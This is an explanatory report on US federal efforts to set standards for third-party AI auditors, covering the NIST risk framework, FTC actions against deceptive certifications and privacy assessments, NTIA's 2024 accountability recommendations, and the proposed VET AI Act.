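# US federal approaches to standards for AI auditors, from NIST to the VET AI Act

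## What an AI audit is, and what NIST and the FTC provided before 2024

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of how a company handles it, against stated claims or criteria. Companies can check their own products, but a customer usually has more reason to trust a third-party auditor, meaning a person or firm outside the company. No US federal law sets general rules for who may audit an AI system, what method auditors must follow, how independent they must be, or what happens after a bad audit. Federal efforts to fill this gap picked up in March 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published recommendations on AI accountability. Senators introduced the VET AI Act, a bill on outside evaluation, later in 2024 and again in 2025, and House members proposed in 2026 to license verifiers of the most advanced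 models. Before 2024, the main institutions available were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against businesses that deceive their customers.

### What a standard for audits could cover

When a vendor advertises its software for ranking job applicants as "independently tested for bias," an employer learns very little from that claim.

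The employer does not know what counts as passing. Suppose the software recommends 30 of every 100 men who apply and 24 of every 100 women. One auditor might find that gap acceptable and another might call it discrimination. A standard for the system itself would set the threshold. Without one, "tested" means only that someone measured the software, and the results may have been unfavorable.

The employer also doesn't know how the auditor got the numbers. The auditor might have run ten thousand real applications from the employer's industry through the software, or two hundred invented ones that the vendor supplied. The auditor might have tested last year's version of the software, or tested nothing and just read the vendor's report. Only a standard for audit methods would rule out some of these possibilities.

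The auditor could be a statistician with no stake in the result or a consultancy that hopes to sell the vendor more work. Certification is a formal statement that a system, firm or person meets a standard. Accreditation is recognition by an authority that an auditor or laboratory is competent to audit, test or certify. The vendor could hold a certificate from a body that has not been accredited.

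A standard for auditors might also settle their liability for mistakes. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it can make a person liable for the resulting harm even if they didn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, an auditor who sincerely reports that hiring software is fair, having failed to notice that the test data contained no applicants over fifty, may have been negligent.

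### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST develops measurements, technical standards and guidance, and has no general power to regulate companies. On January 26, 2023, it published its main document on AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which Congress had directed it to write. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems (NIST, 2023). Its aims are for society to benefit from AI and to be protected from its potential harms (Tabassi, 2023).

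The framework's core has four functions. Under Govern, a company sets its policies and decides who answers for AI risks. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, what it depends on and whom it could hurt. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it responds to the risks it has found. NIST calls the testing work TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need done. NIST advises companies to test a system before deployment and throughout the system's operation, and encourages independent review to reduce bias and conflicts of interest, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework 1.0*.

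The framework goes little further than that encouragement. It treats internal experts who did not build the system as an alternative to independent assessors, so a company can have its system reviewed without hiring anyone. NIST also noted that some organizations may apply only a subset of the framework's categories (*NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework*).

So the hiring vendor could write an AI policy, list the ways its software might discriminate, have a second in-house team test for them, fix the worst problem, and truthfully say that it follows the NIST framework. If it did hire an outside auditor, the framework would not require that person to have any qualification or accreditation, and the auditor would not answer to NIST for careless work. The framework is a reasonable guide to what a company should check, but it sets almost no standards for auditors because NIST wrote it to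 help organizations manage risk.

### How the FTC reaches a false claim of testing

The FTC has power over companies under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

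Neither test mentions AI, but both still apply to it. The vendor's advertisement is false if no one tested the hiring software, and the word "independently" is false if the tester was the vendor's own subsidiary. National Law Review's *FTC Brings Dozen AI-Washing Enforcement Cases in 2025, Targeting Overstated AI Claims*, which is a press release and therefore not an ideal source, describes FTC guidance from 2023 and 2024 that flagged companies for implying independent verification of an AI system where none existed. DLA Piper (2026) concluded from a case against the marketing business CMG that the FTC will act over deceptive AI-related claims whether the victims are businesses or individuals, so it makes no difference that the vendor's customers are employers.

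An auditor can also deceive, because a certificate is a claim. The FTC's best precedents on deceptive certificates come from website privacy, where private firms sold seals for companies to display to visitors.

ControlScan was one of these firms. From about October 2005 it offered seals that, when clicked, opened a window describing how ControlScan had verified the site's privacy or security protections. According to the FTC complaint (2010), ControlScan controlled the design and wording. When it announced the settlement, the FTC alleged that the company had provided several of its seals with "little or no verification." The seals also displayed the current date, though ControlScan reviewed no site daily, reviewed some weekly and gave others no ongoing review. The FTC barred further misrepresentations and made ControlScan tell its clients to take the seals down. It also obtained a $750,000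 judgment, which it suspended because the company could not pay, and the founder gave up $102,000.

TRUSTe, a much better-known company, told the public that it recertified every company with its privacy seal each year. In November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit corporation in 2008, but clients kept describing it as a non-profit in language that TRUSTe had originally written for them. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March 2015, required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting its certification process or giving clients the means to mislead others about it. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges TRUSTe's Certified Privacy Seals Misled Consumers* found nothing in the order about consequences for the companies with unearned seals.

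In both cases the FTC held the certifier to its own promises. It did not allege that TRUSTe's criteria were too weak or its reviewers unqualified. If TRUSTe had promised a check only every five years and carried it out, the main charge would have disappeared, even though a check that old is worth little. The FTC went further only on children's privacy, where TRUSTe ran an officially recognized compliance program under a federal statute, COPPA. There the FTC could add to existing reporting duties by requiring more detailed annual reports and ten years of records. No such statute covers AI auditors.

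### The Facebook assessments

The FTC has also ordered audits. Its privacy settlements often require periodic checks by an outside firm, and the best-known example is its settlement with Facebook. After charging that Facebook had told users their information would stay private and then shared it, the FTC (2012) announced that the company would have to obtain "biennial privacy audits from an independent third party" for 20 years.

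The privacy "audits" under FTC orders were less rigorous than the name suggests. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examined the redacted reports on Google and Facebook and found that both companies had chosen a format called attestation. Management lists its privacy controls, picks the criteria for judging them and asserts that the controls work. An outside firm then looks for evidence that supports the assertion. Google's list had seven points, including that the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it. The supporting evidence included a published privacy policy and training for some staff. One security expert whom Gray quotes compared a similar arrangement to a high-jumper who builds the bar, sets its height and then gets a certificate for clearing it. Another said that an assessor checks whether a company has a policy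 against weak passwords, while an auditor tries to set a weak password to see what happens.

Gray did not have the unredacted reports or the contracts behind them, so some of the testing may have been better than it looks, but later events at Facebook make that hard to believe. Between 2014 and 2016 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through an app that most of them had never used. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which carried out Facebook's assessments, covered those years in its reports for 2013–15 and 2015–17, and in each one it found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that sued the FTC for the records, compared the dates. It also published letters from 2015 and 2017 in which FTC staff asked whether PwC had properly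 covered the companies Facebook had bought. By EPIC's account, the FTC accepted the assurances it received and did not inquire further. EPIC had been complaining about Facebook since 2009 and is not a neutral source, but the quoted finding comes directly from PwC's reports.

PwC may well have done what its contract called for. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* reports that the firm appeared to concede to The New York Times that in an assessment, unlike an audit, the company being assessed sets the standard. By March 2019 the FTC was reviewing its approach, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019).

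The new settlement that July included a $5 billion penalty and changed the assessor's duties. The FTC (2019) now required the assessor to gather facts, sample and test independently, and not to rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove. In the same announcement, the FTC listed actions against Cambridge Analytica, its former chief executive and the app's developer, but none against PwC.

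These terms seem to have made a difference. In May 2023 the FTC announced that Protiviti, the assessor under the new order, had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* quotes Protiviti as writing that the problems would take "substantial additional work." But Protiviti was a different firm from the earlier assessor, and the company was already in disgrace, so the new terms may not fully explain the findings. The FTC then proposed to go further and bar Facebook's parent, Meta, from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps. That would give a private assessor something like a veto. Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order, and the dispute was still going on in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject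 Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026).

So far, the company has been held responsible for a bad assessment under these orders. Gray cites a 2017 case in which the government sued Upromise, alleging that it had submitted assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope." There is also an argument that a favorable assessment should protect the company. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from a 2015 action against LifeLock, arguing that the FTC should not fault data security that a third-party assessor had approved. Gray wanted the FTC to state plainly that obtaining an assessment is not by itself a safe harbor.

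### AI claims in 2025 and 2026

The FTC's recent AI cases follow the older pattern, but in the Workado case the agency also explained why the product fell short of its claim. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* reports that the FTC attributed the low accuracy to the underlying model, which had only learned to classify academic writing. The hiring vendor could easily make the same mistake by testing its software on engineers and selling it to hospitals.

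The FTC approved its final order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising*. Workado may make accuracy claims only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them, and it must keep its testing protocols, data and statistical analyses. The order does not bind other sellers of AI tools, and Hudson Cook's *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* gives its term as 20 years.

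Defendants can end up paying only a small part of a judgment. In 2026 the startup Air AI settled charges that it had cost small businesses millions of dollars by misleading them. The judgment was for $18 million, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay $50,000 because they could not afford the rest.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). That December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could help users produce fake reviews. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. A false claim that a product was independently tested is the kind of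 statement the FTC still pursues.

### The rule that the FTC did not write

When the FTC enforces the law case by case, it usually acts late and with limited powers. It typically cannot collect civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. The company must already be under an order and then break it. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the agency can win money back for customers only if it has evidence of fraudulent or dishonest conduct. The FTC described these weaknesses in its August 2022 notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security*, which asked the public whether it should write general rules. With a rule in force, it could have sought up to $46,517 per violation, including first violations, according to EPIC's *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security*.

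Several of the 95 questions in that notice were about audits. The FTC asked whether companies should have to certify that their automated decision-making meets clear standards of accuracy, validity and reliability, and whether the FTC or a third party should set those standards. It also asked whether third-party audits should be an ongoing requirement, and how far companies' trade secrets should limit the auditor's role. It did not ask what qualifies someone to be an auditor, or how independent of the company the auditor must be.

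Comments closed that November, and no rule followed. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

The remaining case is the hiring-software vendor whose auditor was independent and sincere but not very competent. NIST can tell the vendor how to test properly, but the vendor is free to ignore it. The FTC could try to argue that "independently tested" implies competent testing, but it has no general standard of its own for judging an audit inadequate. It would also probably be acting after employers had bought the software and applicants had lost jobs because of it.

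## The NTIA's 2024 report on auditor independence, certification and liability

NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy but is not a regulator. When it examined AI audits in 2023, it could therefore recommend consequences for careless auditors but could not impose them or require anyone else to.

NTIA published a request for comment in the Federal Register on April 13, 2023, with 34 questions about audits, certifications and other ways of giving outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. Comments were due by June 12. NTIA received more than 1,440, and an NTIA employee read every one, according to the introduction to the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organizations. Industry sent roughly 48 percent of the organizations' comments, nonprofit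 advocates 37 percent, and universities and other research bodies 15 percent.

The commenters disagreed about what "accountability" covers. SIIA (2023), a software industry association, asked whether it includes enforcement, liability and redress. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2023), the Center for Growth and Opportunity complained that NTIA had overlooked society's existing accountability mechanisms. NTIA published its report on March 27, 2024, with eight recommendations, three of which bear directly on auditors.

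### The accountability chain

NTIA organized its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) around what it called the AI accountability chain, which it set out in the executive summary.

The chain starts with information. A developer documents its system, discloses how it works and gives evaluators access to it. The hiring-software vendor, for example, would tell an auditor where its training data came from and let the auditor run the software. The auditor then evaluates the system, perhaps with red-teaming, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. The last step is consequences. Employers might stop buying the software, a regulator might step in, or a rejected applicant might sue.

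Each step depends on the others. NTIA pointed out that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable, because customers, regulators or courts still have to act on what they learn. They also need that information before they can act. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told NTIA that people who suspect discrimination may not know whether software played a part in the decision.

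The chain has very little to do with holding auditors accountable. NTIA focused on the companies that develop and deploy AI systems, so the consequences at the end of the chain fall on them. Auditors supply evidence in the middle, but no step deals with an auditor who supplies bad evidence. NTIA discussed that problem in its chapters on evaluation, certification and liability, though mostly by reporting what commenters had proposed.

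### Independence from the audited company

NTIA saw some value in companies evaluating themselves. It wrote in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and benefited from easy access to the relevant material. It also took seriously a warning from BSA, a software trade group, that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results.

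The NTIA concluded that self-assessments are "unlikely to be sufficient," since a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. IEEE, the engineers' association, called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest." Consumer Reports (2023) wanted external, adversarial audits as well as internal ones, and wanted auditors to be able to report their findings directly to regulators.

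An outside auditor can have conflicts of interest too. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) called it "relatively uncontroversial" that a professional standard should define independence. Some commenters, including ForHumanity, a nonprofit that provides AI audit services, wanted to borrow the definition in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which governs the auditors of public companies. Another model was the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires annual audits of the largest online platforms and judges independence partly by what services the auditor has sold to the platform in the previous 12 months. Under a similar rule for AI, a consultancy that helped a vendor design its hiring software within the past year might have to wait before auditing it.

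Rules like these deal with an auditor's other business but do much less about the audit fee itself. CDT argued that companies may avoid rigorous auditors when they could hire more superficial ones, as quoted in NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). This seems right, and it applies even to an auditor with no other connection to the vendor, because that auditor would still like to be hired again next year. The research institute Data & Society suggested finding other sources of funding for audits.

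NTIA proposed more federal support, including education, research money and prizes, and enough government expertise to provide a "backstop" when private auditors fall short. These measures might produce more auditors and catch some bad audits, but NTIA did not recommend taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited.

### Who would certify the auditors

Goodman wrote, using the wording of the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, that auditors should be subject to professional licensing, ethical standards and independent quality control, such as inspections and peer review. ForHumanity wanted certified auditors to have expert-level skills, follow a code of ethics and protect confidential information. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, another commenter, thought the government should be involved in credentialing, partly because this could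 reduce the security risks of giving outsiders access to AI systems.

Few people could have met a demanding standard in 2024. The data company Databricks told NTIA that the audit ecosystem was not mature enough for mandatory third-party audits, and Anthropic said that red-teaming talent was concentrated in private AI labs. Excluding everyone with recent ties to those labs might rule out many of the people who understood the systems best, but admitting them all would make "third-party" audits less independent. Goodman acknowledged this dilemma, hoped that new certification programs would help, and suggested that transparency about an audit's methods and goals "may be the most important check on quality."

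Transparency would help when an auditor fails to notice that the test data contains no applicants over fifty. If the auditor had to publish the ages in the sample, a careful employer could spot the gap, though a less careful one would probably read only the conclusion.

In its *Recommendations* (2024), NTIA called for auditor certifications and for "mechanisms for regulatory recognition" of the appropriate ones. This seems to describe a system in which private bodies certify auditors and regulators decide which certificates count, but NTIA did not name a body for either role.

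### Whether to require audits

Commenters disagreed most clearly about whether audits should be mandatory, and NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) names many of them. The labor federation AFL-CIO considered voluntary evaluations insufficient. GovAI, a research organization, wanted developers to undergo third-party audits before and after releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should suffice on some issues, including testing before release. BSA preferred requiring companies to conduct internal impact assessments.

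HRPA, a human-resources association, opposed any requirement for third-party audits in employment at that time. It argued that mature, accepted standards for measuring bias and fairness did not yet exist, and that audits might be burdensome and violate companies' intellectual property rights. The argument about standards is strong, because a legal duty to audit would not establish how much bias is acceptable.

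Cost was also in dispute. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology center estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the Certification Working Group called the costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both could be right, since a sum that a large AI lab could easily afford might ruin a small vendor. NTIA thought the costs were manageable and collected several ideas for reducing them. One was "structured transparency," in which the auditor gets answers to specific questions about the data without receiving all of it.

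NTIA supported mandatory audits in some high-risk situations. It acknowledged that auditing every high-risk system might not yet be feasible and that the requirements might need to take effect later. It also expected requirements to help the auditing profession grow faster. Few people will train as AI auditors if nobody has to hire one, so announcing a requirement well in advance is a sensible way to begin. NTIA did not suggest a date.

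### The comparison with financial auditing

Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, compared AI audits to financial audits in January 2024, according to Nextgov's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems* (2024). NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) examines the comparison in detail.

Public companies in the United States prepare their accounts under rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit. An outside accounting firm then audits them under standards from a second nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, oversees this work and approves the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget. Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other accounting scandals.

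The PCAOB is the most relevant part for AI auditors because it supervises the auditors themselves. It registers, inspects and investigates accounting firms, and can punish them. A similar body for AI could use a routine inspection to ask the auditor of the hiring system why the test sample included nobody over fifty, without waiting for an applicant to sue.

NTIA called the financial structure "relatively effective" but noted that it has critics. PwC recommended the financial reporting system to policymakers as "the gold standard." The Center for Audit Quality (2023) said that public company auditors could play an important role in checking compliance with AI safety standards. These commenters know auditing well, but they also speak for firms that would like AI auditing work. PwC also found Facebook's privacy controls effective during the Cambridge Analytica years.

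Financial auditors check accounts against accounting principles that the SEC recognizes as generally accepted, but AI auditors had no equivalent for fairness or safety. A PCAOB for AI could therefore have inspected whether auditors followed their methods, but it would have struggled to judge whether those methods were good.

NTIA listed several ideas from the comments. One was an oversight board, similar to the PCAOB, that would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another would require public companies to assess their own controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor attest to the result. This resembles the old Facebook assessments and would improve on them only if someone other than management chose the criteria. NTIA did not include either idea in its eight recommendations. Its closest recommendation was for the government to build up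 expertise across sectors, which could include some oversight of certification and a national registry of AI audits.

### What NTIA said about liability

NTIA asked federal agencies to work with stakeholders on recommendations for applying existing liability rules to harm from AI systems and, where needed, adding to those rules. The recommendations were meant to help determine who is responsible along the "value chain," which runs from the developer of a model to the business that uses it. If hiring software discriminated, for example, the responsible party might be the vendor, the employer or the company that built the underlying model. As a first step, NTIA supported a government meeting of legal experts and other stakeholders, including affected communities.

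Davidson also wanted tech companies to be liable for failing to honor their own terms of service, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA’s Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of ‘High-Risk’ AI Systems* (2024).

NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) addresses auditor liability mainly by asking whether auditors who get an audit wrong should be liable only as service providers or also as "public fiduciaries." A service provider answers to its client, in this case the vendor, which has little reason to complain about a favorable audit, at least until something goes wrong. A public fiduciary would also owe a duty to the public, so an employer who relied on the audit might be able to sue, and perhaps a rejected applicant too.

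NTIA left its own question about liability unanswered, describing AI liability as "largely beyond the scope of this Report" and expecting courts, agencies and legislatures to work it out. Its recommendations add only that a healthy practice of independent evaluation may depend on both exposure to liability, "perhaps for auditors," and protection from it, "perhaps for researchers." This leans slightly toward making auditors liable, but it is too tentative to count as a position. NTIA recommended neither allowing lawsuits against negligent auditors nor shielding auditors from them.

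Among the commenters, ForHumanity wanted auditors to be liable for "false assurance of compliance." The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, argued against transferring absolute liability to auditors, because this would wrongly assume that they can audit for novel risks. It preferred that developers, deployers and auditors share liability. It also warned of "liability-washing," in which a company commissions an audit to escape responsibility.

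Other commenters wanted to protect auditors. ACT-IAC, a group of government and technology company members, supported giving external auditors liability waivers, extensive access to systems and the right to publish. Mozilla's audit-tooling project worried about retaliation against auditors who publish unfavorable results.

Mozilla worried that a vendor might punish an auditor for finding too much, while ForHumanity worried that an auditor might wrongly tell the public that a system complies. A law could address both concerns by protecting auditors who publish honest criticism and still letting an employer sue over a careless certificate. A blanket waiver would protect both kinds of auditor, so much depends on how lawmakers draft the law.

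ForHumanity thought that if auditors can be liable, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. NTIA's list of audit questions is much looser. It includes whether the data is of "adequate relevance and breadth" and whether the company has mitigated risks "to a sufficient degree." These are good questions, but two competent auditors could answer them differently, and a court would have trouble calling either one negligent. Negligence would be easier to establish in the case of the missing applicants over fifty.

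### The three recommendations side by side

| Recommendation | What federal agencies would do | What NTIA left open |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for audits and auditors | Work with stakeholders on what an audit covers, how auditors conduct it and how auditors obtain certification | Who issues the certificates, and whether auditors need one |
| Liability rules and standards | Work with stakeholders on recommendations about responsibility for harm from AI systems | Whether a negligent auditor is liable, and to whom |
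| Required independent evaluations | Use existing or new powers to require evaluations of some high-risk systems, in some cases both before and after release | Which systems count as high-risk, and when the duty begins |

NTIA told policymakers that they could consider its recommendations independently. That is procedurally possible, but adopting only the third would be risky because vendors would have to buy audits from an industry with no agreed qualifications and no clear liability for mistakes. Many would presumably buy the cheapest. Adopting only the first would be much safer, since guidelines do little harm if nobody uses them.

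### The case for voluntary frameworks

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the report on the day it came out. According to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar wanted companies to spend their money on people who build and install AI, and opposed policies that would "divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers." Omaar also argued that voluntary frameworks are more adaptable and effective in a fast-changing field.

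NTIA had heard similar arguments from commenters and responded that duties should follow risk. According to its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), independent evaluation "may be necessary for the riskiest systems." Software that rejects job applicants might need an outside audit, but software that suggests songs probably would not. Davidson told reporters that what counts as high risk would vary by sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024).

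This answers part of the objection about money, because most companies would pay nothing, but it helps a small company in a high-risk field less. It also doesn't show that regulators could keep the rules up to date, and Omaar is right about that. Auditors had few settled tests in 2024, and a rule that required a bad test could have lasted for years. But NIST's framework was already voluntary, and its adaptability doesn't help a rejected applicant if the vendor ignores it.

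### What became of the recommendations

NTIA expected some of the work on audit guidelines to come from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed NIST to start creating guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming.

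NIST asked the public for advice on these tasks. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged that outside auditors get sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. In July 2024, NIST published a generative AI companion to its risk framework, and its new AI Safety Institute released draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. These documents were mainly for organizations managing their own risks and did not create a certification for auditors.

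President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. NIST's risk framework did not depend on the order, and NIST could still write voluntary guidance, but it was no longer under a presidential order to develop guidance on auditing. Later that year the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

NTIA's proposal for mandatory audits did not become a general federal requirement, but the VET AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would partly carry out NTIA's first recommendation. The bill's purposes include developing voluntary technical guidelines for internal and external checks of AI systems, according to the copy at Congress.wiki (2025).

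## What the VET AI Act would require, and its path through the Senate

The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, and would set up a committee to advise on who is qualified to check them. Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced it in July 2024 as S. 4769 and again in July 2025 as S. 2615.

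### Internal and external assurance

The current text, the U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), uses "assurance" to mean an independent evaluation of an AI system. In internal assurance, a company evaluates its own system, with reporting lines that encourage impartiality and prevent conflicts of interest. In external assurance, a "nonaffiliated third party" evaluates the system, following either NIST's guidelines or other voluntary standards that experts have agreed on.

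Both kinds of evaluator would verify a company's claims about its system, including whether the system is fit for its purpose, or look for significant errors and weaknesses. The hiring-software vendor's second in-house team could provide internal assurance if it reported to, say, the board and not the head of sales. Only the definition of external assurance mentions "negative societal impact," so an outside evaluator might also examine whether the software was keeping older workers out of a whole industry.

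### Who counts as an outsider

A nonaffiliated third party would have to meet four conditions. It must not share an owner or corporate control with the system's developer or deployer, and must be able to demonstrate "financial independence" from them. It must not employ anyone who also works for either of them. It must also be a "qualified evaluator" with expertise in data privacy, security and AI risk management, and be familiar with the type of system it is evaluating.

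The ownership condition is clear and would exclude the vendor's own subsidiary. The employment condition is also clear, but it seems too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. It would bar a university from evaluating a Google system if one of its professors, in any department, held a part-time job at Google. Yet it would let an audit firm hire the vendor's chief engineer and audit the vendor the next day, as long as the engineer had resigned first.

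The bill doesn't define financial independence, but it probably allows a vendor to pay an auditor an ordinary fee. A strict reading would disqualify any auditor the vendor pays, leaving hardly anyone to provide external assurance except volunteers and people with outside funding, yet the bill orders a study of market demand for the service. It is much less clear whether a small firm would qualify if it earned 60 percent of its revenue from one vendor, or whether a consultancy would if it had recently sold the vendor design advice. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the bill has no rule about an auditor's other recent work for the vendor.

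The VET AI Act would not put anyone in charge of deciding whether an evaluator is qualified. It lists fields of expertise but requires no exam, license or minimum experience. The committee that is supposed to advise on qualifications would not exist until after NIST had published its guidelines, so until then evaluators would in practice judge their own qualifications.

An evaluator that failed the test would face no penalty under the bill, but the definition might still help the FTC. The agency has no definition that specific for "independently tested." If the vendor instead advertised "external assurance under the NIST guidelines" and the evaluator turned out to be a sister company, the FTC could compare the claim with a definition in federal law.

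### What NIST would have to write

NIST would develop the guidelines with public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. It would identify voluntary standards on consumer privacy, harm to individuals, dataset quality, disclosure to outsiders, and companies' internal controls. It would also explain how to check a system on each subject and define common terms for testing methods.

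In the guidelines, NIST would also recommend how a company should decide when to commission an evaluation and how much it should cover. It would suggest how to disclose the results, record any fixes and protect trade secrets, and address the minimum information and technical resources that a company should give its evaluator.

That last item may be the most useful. If the vendor handed over only two hundred invented applications, an auditor could point to NIST's guidelines and ask for more. NIST could also use the material on dataset quality to warn auditors about a test sample with no applicants over fifty.

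The VET AI Act would require NIST's guidelines to cover "methods to assess and mitigate harms," but it would not require NIST to define what results a system needs to pass an audit. An auditor could follow those methods correctly and still not know, for example, how large a difference between a system's results for men and women is acceptable.

### The committee and the Commerce study

Once NIST had published the guidelines, the commerce secretary would appoint an advisory committee of up to 20 people. At least one would come from each of 12 kinds of organization, including AI developers, firms that assess AI, consumer groups, civil rights groups and labor unions. The committee would look at how other fields license, certify or accredit the bodies that check compliance with rules, then make recommendations on evaluators' qualifications, licensing, independence and accountability, and on whether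 existing accreditation programs could be combined to cover AI. The secretary would have to consider the recommendations but would not have to follow them.

The secretary would also study whether the firms that evaluate AI have enough skilled people, tools and computing power, how they protect confidential information, and how much demand there is for their work. The study would include whether laboratories in NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program could provide external assurance. NIST already uses this program to accredit laboratories for other work, such as testing voting systems.

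This provision is the closest the bill comes to a working accreditation scheme, and it is sensible because NIST would not have to build a new institution. It would be difficult to apply to hiring software, though, because there is no detailed specification for fairness like the one laboratories use to test voting machines.

### How long it would take

If the president had signed the bill on January 1, 2027, NIST would have until January 1, 2028, to publish its guidelines. If it used the whole year, the secretary would have until March 31, 2028, to set up the committee and begin the study. The committee's recommendations and the study's results could arrive as late as March 31, 2029, about two years and three months after enactment.

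Even then, no one would have to act on the recommendations. NIST would have to review its guidelines at least every two years, so it could take the committee's advice into account in a later edition, but the bill does not require it to.

The order of these steps is hard to justify, because the committee's first job is to study licensing and accreditation in other fields, which it could start immediately. The senators could save a year or more by letting the committee and NIST work at the same time.

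### What would happen after a careless audit

The bill would not require any company to buy an audit, and it has no rule on liability. If the hiring vendor's auditor overlooked the missing applicants over fifty, existing contract and tort law would determine who could sue.

The vendor, as the auditor's client, could sue for breach of contract. An employer that relied on the report would have a harder time suing. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on their certificate but was not their client, and state courts have since taken different approaches. A rejected applicant, who probably never saw the report, would have an even weaker case.

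NIST's guidelines could affect such lawsuits indirectly. Courts often accept published standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves, so an auditor who ignored clear advice to check the ages in a sample would need to justify the omission. Following the guidelines could also protect an auditor who still missed something.

### From a speech to a committee vote

Senator Hickenlooper first proposed auditing standards for AI in a speech in Boulder on February 5, 2024. He said the industry could not be left to "police itself," according to his office's *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency* (2024). It was less clear who should oversee it. When a journalist asked him that June what kind of third party could oversee AI, he began his answer with "it's got to be somebody," according to the Center for AI Policy's *Hickenlooper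 on AI Auditing Standards* (2024).

In early July, Senator Hickenlooper's office announced a bill under which NIST would develop recommendations "for the certification of third-party evaluators." Hickenlooper and Capito introduced it on July 24. In its new press release, Hickenlooper's office removed the words "the certification of" from that sentence. The change may mean little, since both releases also described a committee that would recommend criteria for people seeking certification. But the later wording is more accurate, because the bill would not create a certificate.

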